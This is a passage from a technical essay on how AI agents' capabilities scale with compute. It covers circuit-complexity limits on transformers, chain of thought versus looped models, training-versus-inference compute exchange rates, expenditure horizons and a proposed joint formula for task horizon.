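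Doubling the list adds only one round. But nobody knows how to keep the number of rounds fixed as the list grows, short of making the team exponentially larger. A theorem that David Barrington published in 1989, which *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) restates, suggests why. Any problem that simple circuits can solve in a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of its length can be rewritten as a list of rearrangements of five objects. A fixed number of rounds would therefore be enough for the cups only if it were enough for all those problems. (With four cups, it is enough.)

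Combining steps in pairs doesn't help with every process. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and its two neighbours'. After t steps, a cell depends on 2t + 1 of the original cells, so a table that skips ahead t steps needs 2^(2t + 1) entries. That is about 2 million entries for 10 steps and 3 × 10⁶⁰ for 100. A cleverer shortcut might exist, but Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so a general way to predict it in a few parallel rounds would give a similarly fast parallel method for every problem that computers can solve efficiently.

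### What one pass can compute

Complexity theorists model parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. In the classes below, the number of gates may grow no faster than a power of the input length, n. The classes differ in how deep the circuit may be, and each contains the ones above it.

| Class | Depth of the circuit | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|
| TC⁰ | fixed | adding up a list of numbers |
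| NC¹ | proportional to log n | the five cups |
| TC | a power of log n | whether two points in a network are connected |
| P | a power of n | predicting Rule 110 |

A transformer, the standard design for language models, processes all its input text in parallel, one layer after another. With a fixed number of layers, it behaves like a circuit of fixed depth, however long the text is. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the proofs that place a single pass inside TC⁰. These proofs usually assume that the numbers of layers and attention heads stay fixed as the input length n grows, and that calculations use about log n bits of precision. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses a version of this result for standard attention, in which a TC⁰ circuit approximates the model's output with a vanishingly small error.

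These theorems don't depend on any unproved conjecture. Making the layers wider keeps the model in TC⁰ unless the width grows exponentially. But the conclusion that a model can't track the cups through an arbitrarily long list in one pass depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹.

### What written steps and loops add

When a model writes a token, it can feed the result of one pass back through all the layers. Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so a single token can name the current order, and the model can solve the puzzle by writing a token for the new order after each swap.

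The gain depends on how many tokens the model may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that with about log n tokens, a model stays within L, the class of problems solvable with very little memory. L is fairly close to TC⁰. Short chains add little because a parallel machine can try them all. Ten yes-or-no tokens allow only 1,024 chains, whereas a thousand allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If the number of tokens is proportional to n, a model can track any system with a fixed number of states, including the cups. If it may grow as any power of n, models can solve exactly the problems in P, according to the summary of earlier work in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026).

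*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model that writes T tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates, provided that its internal state grows in proportion to log n. It also proves that written steps let a model solve more problems if the model calculates with a fixed number of bits. If the number of bits grows with log n, the same conclusion depends on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ doesn't contain every problem that polynomial-size circuits can solve.

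Loops also add depth. A looped model can apply the team's method to the cups, combining rearrangements across the whole list on every pass. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that a number of loops proportional to log n is enough to track such systems and to tell whether two points in a network are connected. For 1,024 swaps, ten loops could replace about a thousand written tokens, which is about 100 times fewer sequential steps. But the loops would use about five times as much arithmetic, counting only passes through the main block, because each loop processes all 1,024 swaps while each written token requires processing only one new position.

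All these results concern what a model could compute with some setting of its parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their positive results don't show that a model can learn to use intermediate steps well.

### The unproved conjectures in late 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have proved that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ or that TC is smaller than P. Neither proof is among the 40 groups of theoretical computer science results listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's index of OpenAI's October results. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow explains that the related P versus NP problem is difficult because a proof that P and NP differ has to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights.

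Circuit theorists have only just begun to prove statements much weaker than the separation of P from TC. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a November proof by an OpenAI model was the first to show that a natural problem needs more than a linear number of gates. To separate P from TC, someone would have to show that no polynomial number of gates is enough, though only for shallow circuits.

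Most specialists believe both conjectures, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it was a year ago. OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how long certain logic problems take to solve. In response, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson lowered his probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after a related conjecture was proved (*I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). The refutation doesn't bear directly on TC⁰, NC¹ or TC.

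### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues argue from these results that AI progress on many important problems in reasoning, decision making and the prediction of changing systems requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation.

Liu and colleagues assume that TC is smaller than P, and call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC. By this definition the cup problem is parallel, although a single pass probably can't solve it at every length. On the paper's companion page, they acknowledge that their hypothesis would lose its basis if TC equaled P.

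Liu and colleagues then propose that four kinds of real problem are inherently serial: cellular automata, the motion of many interacting bodies, sequential decisions and mathematical questions. Some of the support is strong. Billiard balls can be arranged so that their collisions carry out any computation, so predicting colliding balls in general is as hard as running an arbitrary program. They also prove that making good choices in certain decision problems requires serial computation. But such arguments show only that a category contains serial problems, not how common those problems are among the ones people want solved.

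The next premise is that a single pass through today's standard models has a fixed depth. Liu and colleagues conclude that such models are "provably incapable" of solving the four kinds of problem in general. The limit on depth is proved, but the conclusion depends on the assumption about complexity classes.

Some practical evidence comes from earlier advances that added sequential steps. Image recognition improved with deeper networks, language models got better at mathematics with chain of thought, and AlphaGo played better when it searched through future moves. In a more controlled comparison of networks trained to control a simulated humanoid, doubling the depth worked better than making the network 16 times wider. In another, one long chain of thought beat a majority vote among many short ones that used the same total number of tokens.

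The historical cases are weaker evidence because these advances changed more than depth. Searching through moves, for example, also increases total computation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that depth is necessary for recognising images, and that not every advance fits the pattern. The controlled comparisons show that sequential computation can be more useful than parallel computation on particular tasks, so a plain operation count is unreliable for those tasks.

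### A loop compared with a reasoning token

A loop passes far more information to the next step than a token does. If a model's state holds 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, a loop passes on about 65,000 bits, while a token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most 17. When processing later tokens, the model can also read the attention entries stored for earlier ones, which hold far more than 17 bits. But each layer reads only the entries made at its own level, so in an ordinary model only the written token can carry a result from the last layer back to the first.

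A model commits to a word at each step of a chain of thought, whereas a looped model might keep several possibilities open in its state. Committing can also be useful, because a small disturbance in the state disappears if the model still picks the same word. In a looped model, the disturbance can grow from one loop to the next, as in the unstable training runs that Prairie and colleagues studied.

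A written token also remains in the context. An agent can return to it thousands of tokens later, copy it into a file before the context fills up, or have a program check it. A loop produces no text, only attention entries that the model can use when processing later tokens.

Formal comparisons mostly favour loops when both methods get the same number of iterations. Saunshi and colleagues, in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), treat chain of thought as a loop that produces one new token per iteration. A looped model can update many positions at once, and they prove that it can imitate chain of thought by limiting which positions it updates. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) also finds that loops can do everything deterministic chain of thought can in the same number of iterations, and strictly more when that number grows as log n. The strict advantage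 depends on the unproved assumption that shallow circuits cannot do the work of deeper ones.

"Deterministic" means that the model makes no random choices. *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) shows that when the model does pick words at random, chain of thought has an advantage over loops on certain problems of approximate counting and sampling. One example is estimating how many solutions a puzzle has by building random solutions one piece at a time. Loops are better suited to calculations in which many intermediate results can be worked out in parallel.

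The same number of loops and tokens can take different amounts of compute, because a loop may update the whole text while a token adds one position. If each loop imitates one token, a model would also need about a thousand loops to imitate a thousand-token chain, far more than the looped models used in training in the experiments on effective parameters.

### How far the theorems apply to agents

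The theorems describe the hardest inputs, and Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method may handle most of the cases that arise in practice. But *Ceiling of a Task* shows that if a version of the rearrangement problem is hard for fixed-depth circuits at every large length, those circuits must also fail on a share of random lists. The likely intuition is that anyone can disguise a particular list as a random one by inserting a random rearrangement after each item and undoing it before the next, which leaves the final order unchanged. A shallow method that worked on nearly all random lists would then work on every list. This result does not directly apply to everyday tasks, which are not random lists of rearrangements.

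The theorems also concern inputs that grow without limit. If a model needed four layers for each round of combining neighbouring rearrangements, 40 layers would be enough for 1,024 swaps. Real models often fail long before they reach a theoretical limit. Adding a list of numbers is in TC⁰, for example, so complexity theory doesn't explain why even very large models failed at short lists when Sinha and colleagues tested them without written reasoning. The models probably either hadn't learned a reliable method or made too many small errors carrying one out.

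A shortage of sequential steps seems even less likely to limit a working agent. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens with a 40-layer model runs 4 million layers in sequence. It can also write a short program that tracks the cups and let an ordinary processor make a billion swaps. Much of the rest of an agent's work is parallel, such as searching many files or trying several repairs. Other tasks depend mainly on knowledge that the agent has or can look up.

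Some serial problems also have useful approximate versions. Predicting the position of every particle in a room ten seconds from now requires following a long chain of collisions, but someone who only wants the temperature can skip them. Liu and colleagues recommend changing the task in this way when it is too serial for the available models, though this isn't an option for an engineer who needs an exact simulation.

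### Serial steps as the index

Counting serial steps instead of operations would account for the difference between the two Sudoku cases. The count described earlier adds up the layers a model passes through in sequence while it writes. In the hypothetical model with four loops, adding a fifth loop to a run of 10,000 tokens adds 350,000 layer steps, the same as writing about 2,400 more tokens, so an index based on this count would treat the two changes as equal.

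Measured gains give little reason to think that loops and tokens are interchangeable. Huginn improved very little beyond 16 loops, while the best agents were still improving on some tasks with budgets of millions of tokens. Even for an ideal model, ten loops and a thousand written tokens reach the same answer in the cups example, but the chain of thought would score about 100 times higher on the index.

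Steps can also run in sequence without making a computation meaningfully deeper. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, turn random noise into a picture over many steps. Liu and colleagues prove that if each step is a TC⁰ computation, even infinitely many steps can't, with high probability, solve a problem outside TC⁰. Their proof assumes that the complexity of the data doesn't grow with the size of the problem. A fixed number of steps then comes close to the final result, and the rest only refine it. In one study of depth estimation (judging how far away objects are), 100 steps gave nearly the same results as 5.

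To make up for what a count of serial steps leaves out, an index could combine it with a measure of width or total operations, but the exchange rate would depend on the task. Amdahl's law, which Liu and colleagues cite, gives the speed-up from using p processors when a share s of the work has to be done in sequence:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/p)

If 10% of the work must be done sequentially, ten processors make it 5.3 times faster, and a thousand make it 9.9 times faster. If 50% must be sequential, the speed-ups are 1.8 and 2.0 times. Extra width therefore helps much less on the more serial task, so a formula that combines depth and width correctly for one set of tasks can be wrong for another.

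## Exchange rates between training and inference compute

A developer can extend a model's task horizon by using more compute to train it or by letting it use more compute on each run. According to published rules of thumb, making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. The exchange rate varies with the task, the model and the size of the budget, so a forecaster can't use one fixed rate to add the two kinds of compute together.

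### What a tenfold saving in training costs

The rule of thumb dates from 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length. Villalobos and Atkinson compared several techniques for trading one kind of compute for the other, such as training a smaller model on more text so that each token takes less compute to produce. They concluded that each technique could typically cut training compute by a factor of about 10 in exchange for 10 to 100 times the inference compute. They warned, in a passage quoted in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, that techniques and domains varied too much for a precise general figure. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives the relation in reverse, with 10 times the inference compute often helping as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute.

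A newer estimate, from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), is that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, or a factor of 25. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the paper during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose technical governance team has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Longer reasoning might let developers get around such a limit.

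Ruiloba Portilla combined public benchmark results from the testing company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. He sorted the results into bands by training compute and by tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each combination. The headline figure comes from one benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens over the whole benchmark, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. That is a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, so the published numbers don't reproduce the headline figure of 1.4.

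Even the factor of 14 is uncertain. Each training band covers a factor of about three, so models in two bands that are nominally ten times apart could differ in training compute by 3 to 30 times. The bands also contain different models with different release dates and algorithms. In addition, the analysis counts tokens, and each token takes fewer operations in a smaller model. If developers increase parameters and training text equally, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters. A factor of 14 in tokens is then about 4.5 in operations, and a factor of 25 is about 8. Both are below the 2023 range, although Ruiloba Portilla describes the result as in line with it.

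Elasticities from earlier studies allow a rough check of Ruiloba Portilla's figure. Suppose task horizon is proportional to training compute to the power γ and to tokens to the power ε. A model with a tenth of the training compute then needs 10^(γ/ε) times the tokens to reach the same horizon. With γ at 0.454 (from the Llama and Qwen models) and ε at one third, the factor is 23. With ε at 0.65 (from AISI's cybersecurity tasks), it is 5. The factor of 23 is close to Ruiloba Portilla's figure, but γ and ε come from different models and tasks, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

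### Limits to the exchange

If each tenfold reduction in training compute requires 25 times as many tokens, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would need about 16,000 times as many tokens to match one trained with 10²⁷. Ruiloba Portilla doubts that this would work, because scores levelled off at high token counts in every release period. This pattern suggests a limit, but the curves join averages for different models, so they don't show how any one model would score with more tokens. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* also limits the exchange to a range that is often a few orders of magnitude. Beyond that range, each further saving in one kind of compute requires increasing amounts of the other.

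Two of OpenAI's open-weight models give a cleaner comparison because they came out on the same day. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, took about nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b. When reasoning effort went from low to high, the larger model's score on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, rose 5.15 times as much per additional token as the smaller model's, with tokens measured on a logarithmic scale. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools while dealing with a customer.

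Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models gain more per token on harder and perhaps longer tasks. The comparison covers only two models and two effort settings, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding. The essay also concludes that inference replaces training most effectively on such tasks, but its slopes imply the opposite, because if the larger model gains more from each extra token, the smaller one falls further behind as both reason for longer.

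### A joint formula for repeated attempts

The closest published formula to a joint index of training and inference concerns repeated attempts instead of longer reasoning. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, let a model answer each question k times and counted a success if any answer was right. They measured the loss as the negative logarithm of the chance of success and modelled it as

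L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

where N is parameters, D is training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants (this γ is not the elasticity of task horizon). The first three terms are the usual formula for loss, and the last shrinks as the number of attempts grows. They fitted the formula to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters.

The researchers then fixed both the training compute, 6ND, and the compute per output token across all attempts, 2Nk. An inference budget equal to one pass through a 70-billion-parameter model allows 100 attempts with a 700-million-parameter model. Under such budgets, the best choice is a much smaller model trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. A second formula, which models accuracy directly, led to the same conclusion. Models the team trained this way did better than conventionally trained ones, both before and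 after fine-tuning.

This formula satisfies the separability condition by construction. Parameters and text substitute for each other at the same rate however many attempts the user makes. The best model changes with the number of attempts only because each attempt takes more compute when the model has more parameters. But the rate at which attempts substitute for parameters isn't constant, because the last term is nearly zero once k is large, and further attempts then can't make up for a smaller model.

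That ceiling comes partly from the formula itself. With unlimited attempts, a model that has any chance of answering each question would succeed on all of them, and its loss would fall to zero instead of stopping at the value of the first three terms. The formula can therefore hold only over a limited range of k. Roberts and colleagues also used questions simple enough for small models, and their formula has no term for loops or chain-of-thought length.

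### Training as a shortcut in a search

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) offer a theory of why training and inference compute can replace each other. They consider tasks with a checker, such as a program that tests code. An agent can always solve such a task by trying every possible answer, so training only reduces the time the search takes.

Suppose a correct solution is T tokens long and a model has a probability p of writing it. The model needs 1/p attempts on average, so the search takes about T/p tokens. Achille and Soatto call the smallest value of T/p over all solutions the "proper time". If training raises p from one in a million to one in a thousand, the search becomes a thousand times faster. Information theory measures the same change in bits: a solution with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to encode, and each bit that training saves halves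 the search. This gives the theory's main relation,

log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D)

where h is the solution, D is the training data, and I is the number of bits by which the data shorten the description of the solution. Someone who has learned a named theorem, for example, can use it in a proof without having to rediscover its steps.

To predict how the speed-up grows with training, Achille and Soatto need to know how much information old text carries about new text. They assume a generalised form of Hilberg's law, an empirical pattern in human language, in which shared information keeps growing as a power β of the amount of text. For a solution of T tokens and a much larger number n of training tokens, this gives

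log₂(speed-up) ≈ T^β − β × T / n^(1−β)

The first term is the most that training could save, and the second is the shortfall from having only n tokens. The table uses their value for language, β = 0.8, and sets the unknown constant of proportionality to 1, as they do.

| Solution length | Shortfall with 10 trillion training tokens | Shortfall with 100 trillion | Speed-up from ten times the text |
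|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 2.0 bits | 1.3 bits | 1.7-fold |
| 10,000 tokens | 20 bits | 13 bits | 170-fold |

If this is right, no single exchange rate between training text and search time can exist, because extra text is worth far more on long solutions. Keeping the shortfall constant as solutions get longer takes training text in proportion to T^(1/(1−β)). With β at 0.8 that is the fifth power, so solutions twice as long need 32 times the text. (The paper's worked example uses an exponent of 1.25, which doesn't follow from its own equation.)

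Parameters matter in the theory because they store what the model has learned. If storage rather than text is the bottleneck, the shortfall becomes T / M^(1/β − 1), where M is the memory available for useful facts. With β at 0.8, halving the shortfall takes 16 times as much memory. Loops add no storage, and the theory has no term for them.

The relation between information and search time follows almost directly from the definitions. Applying it to real agents requires much stronger assumptions: a reliable checker, a learner that extracts everything useful from its data, and training text that comes from the same source as the solutions. Hilberg's law describes ordinary language, and β may be quite different for chains of thought. The theory also measures a task by the length of its solution, whereas task horizon measures it by how long it takes a human.

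Its ideal solver never levels off, because it keeps trying new possibilities until one passes the check. Real agents often level off, perhaps because they repeat failed ideas or stop looking. Researchers could test the predicted speed-up by training similar models on different amounts of text and measuring how much search each needs for solutions of several lengths.

### Testing for a sideways shift

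If training multiplied the value of every token by a fixed amount, success curves for different models would be shifted copies of one another on a logarithmic token axis. Published curves mostly don't fit this pattern across model generations, because newer models improve mainly in the range of tasks they can do and in reliability, as McFadyen and colleagues found, and less in efficiency. METR also cites Folkerts and colleagues, who found both greater efficiency and deeper skills in simulated cyberattacks.

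AISI's cybersecurity horizons grew about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the larger budget only multiplied the horizon by a fixed factor, the growth rates would be equal. AISI's method of cutting long runs short may explain some of the difference. In its review, METR also warns against inferring a whole curve from a single run.

The gpt-oss results are weaker evidence, because unequal slopes alone don't rule out a shift. Two models can be on different parts of the same S-shaped curve, one where it is steep and the other where it is nearly flat. A proper test needs a range of token budgets wide enough for both models to pass through the same range of scores.

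The same test can be applied to agents and people using METR's review. The ratio of human cost to agent cost is the same at every score only if the human and agent curves are shifted copies of each other. METR usually draws the agent curve as flattening sooner, because on most tasks so far agents have done better on small budgets and people on large ones. In that case, an hour of human work doesn't correspond to a fixed number of tokens, even on a single task, so a formula that converts compute into hours of human work has to let the rate vary with the score.

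### Expenditure horizon

METR's proposed alternative, the expenditure horizon, keeps the budget in the measure. Let s_A(x) be the score an agent reaches after spending x dollars, and s_H(x) the score a person reaches with the same money. The expenditure horizon is the largest x at which

s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

Up to that amount, the agent is at least as good a use of the money as the person, and beyond it the person is better. The measure uses the agent's whole curve, while a time horizon uses only its results at one budget.

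METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT training contest. METR's figure of $2,500 for each 1% improvement assumes roughly 16 hours of work at $150 an hour. Two leading contributors had estimated that six of their improvements, which together gave a 9.8% improvement, took about 140 hours, and METR added a language model's estimates for the other entries. Of the six agents, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, improved the record they started from by about 1.5% and 1%, respectively. The contest's maintainer judged that only 60% and 50% of those gains were good enough to keep.

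The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the assumed human cost 2.5-fold, from $1,000 to $2,500, makes Opus's horizon 27 times as long, and longer than GPT-5.5's. The table also shows that the two agents' curves cross. At its horizon, an agent has gained as much as a person would with the same money, so each entry gives a point on that agent's curve. After spending $160, GPT-5.5 had gained 0.16% and Opus had gained less. By $3,300, Opus was ahead with 1.3%. Shifted copies of a single rising curve can't cross, but the gap at the low end is small enough that it may be noise.

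An expenditure horizon stops being finite once agents do better than people at every budget, and it becomes unstable when the curves for agents and people have similar slopes. Dollar amounts also go out of date quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one collection of benchmarks falls about 73-fold a year, or 27-fold without a group of results distorted by the very expensive o1. Both figures are well above Epoch AI's rough estimate. The expenditure horizon also measures the result of spending without showing how parameters, loops and tokens contributed, so it is better as a description of an agent than as an index for forecasting from compute.

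### Three models with equal operations per run

Schwethelm and colleagues' example of a looped model can be used to compare all three inputs at once. The table describes three models trained on the same text. Each run takes about 2 billion × T operations, excluding attention.

| Model | Effective parameters | Relative training compute | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, no loops | 1 billion | 100% | T |
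| 410 million parameters, looped four times | 580 million | about 103% | T |
| 580 million parameters, no loops | 580 million | 58% | about 1.7T |

All three models use the same number of operations per run. The 1-billion-parameter model has a lower loss than the looped model, whose only advantage is that it uses less memory. The 580-million-parameter model matches the looped model's loss on each token, writes 1.7 times as many tokens and took far less compute to train. Schwethelm and colleagues couldn't settle whether looping helps reasoning more than it lowers loss. If it does, the looped model could do better than either comparison suggests.

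The table uses elasticities from earlier studies to give rough estimates of each model's horizon relative to the looped model's. It assumes that horizon scales as effective parameters to the power 0.59, as estimated between the two smaller Llama models, and as tokens to the power ε.

| Model | ε = one third | ε = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, T tokens | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 410 million parameters, looped, T tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 |
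| 580 million parameters, 1.7T tokens | 1.20 | 1.42 |

The larger model does better if extra tokens bring small gains, and the smaller unlooped model does slightly better if they bring large gains. When ε is one third, the looped model would match the 580-million-parameter model only if looping raised its effective size to about 790 million parameters. The best version trained by Schwethelm and colleagues, which uses hyperconnections, would reach about 690 million.

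Attention changes the ranking again. If T is 10,000 and all the models have 20 layers, attention adds about 40% to the 1-billion model's operations. The 580-million model processes a longer context, so the same total covers only about 1.4T tokens, and the 1-billion model then ranks first at both elasticities. These numbers are illustrative, because models this small would fail most of METR's tasks and the elasticities come from much larger models.

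Measurements on real models also show that operation counts can mislead. *EdgeReasoning* (2025), a study of reasoning models on small devices, compared models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The smaller model, which wrote 811 tokens on average, was more accurate than the larger one when the larger one wrote 91.5 tokens, but less accurate when it wrote 374. Even at 374 tokens, the larger model used about 20% fewer operations than the smaller one, again ignoring attention. The two models belong to different families, so size may not be the only cause of the differences in accuracy.

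### The most defensible joint formula

Three steps can combine the inputs with as few untested assumptions as the evidence allows. The first converts loops into effective parameters:

N_eff = N_once + g(r) × N_rec

The second puts N_eff and the amount of training text, D, into a formula for loss. It then finds C\*, the least compute with which a developer could train an unlooped model to the same loss. Whitfill and colleagues made this adjustment for Llama and Qwen, without loops. The third step predicts the horizon:

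H = k × (A × C\*)^γ × min(T, T_max)^ε

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, T is the number of tokens the agent uses, and T_max is the number beyond which more tokens don't help. The constant k depends on the tasks, the required success rate, the feedback and the agent's software. The formula leaves out operations per run because they determine what a run costs and don't directly affect what it achieves.

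| Term | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| g(r), the value of looping a block | Measured for loss, unknown for task horizon | Four passes are worth 1.3 to 2.5 blocks in formulas that allow for diminishing returns, fitted to models of up to about a billion parameters |
| C\*, adjusted training compute | Measured for unlooped models, assumed for looped ones | The adjustment improved the fit for Llama and Qwen |
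| A, algorithmic efficiency | Assumed | The main estimate, 3.5-fold a year, is itself derived from task horizons |
| γ, elasticity for training | Measured on a narrow sample | 0.454, from two model families released in 2024 |
| ε, elasticity for tokens | Measured, but inconsistent | About 0.31 for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, 0.65 for the best models on AISI's |
| T_max, where the gains end | Unknown | It varies by model and task, and no published formula predicts it |
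| Multiplying training by tokens | Assumed, with evidence against it | Horizons grew faster at AISI's larger token budget |

The last row is the most serious problem, because multiplication is what makes the exchange rate constant. One more term can relax the assumption. With Q standing for A × C\*, and for budgets below T_max,

log H = log k + γ log Q + ε log T + δ × log Q × log T

This formula reduces to the previous one when δ is zero. A positive δ means that better models gain more from each extra token, and the elasticity for tokens becomes ε + δ log Q. AISI's growth rates suggest that δ is positive on cybersecurity tasks, where each doubling of the token budget multiplied the growth rate of horizons by about 1.14.

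With δ in the formula, the extra inference compute needed to offset a tenfold cut in training compute depends on both the model and the token budget. The right-hand side can still serve as a single index if γ, ε and δ keep the same proportions on every set of tasks. The gpt-oss results give some reason to doubt that they do, since the larger model gained more per token on one benchmark and less on another. To estimate δ, researchers would need to test at least two models from one family, each at two token budgets, on tasks of many lengths. Adding loops to the formula would require the same set of runs with a looped model capable enough to work as an agent.
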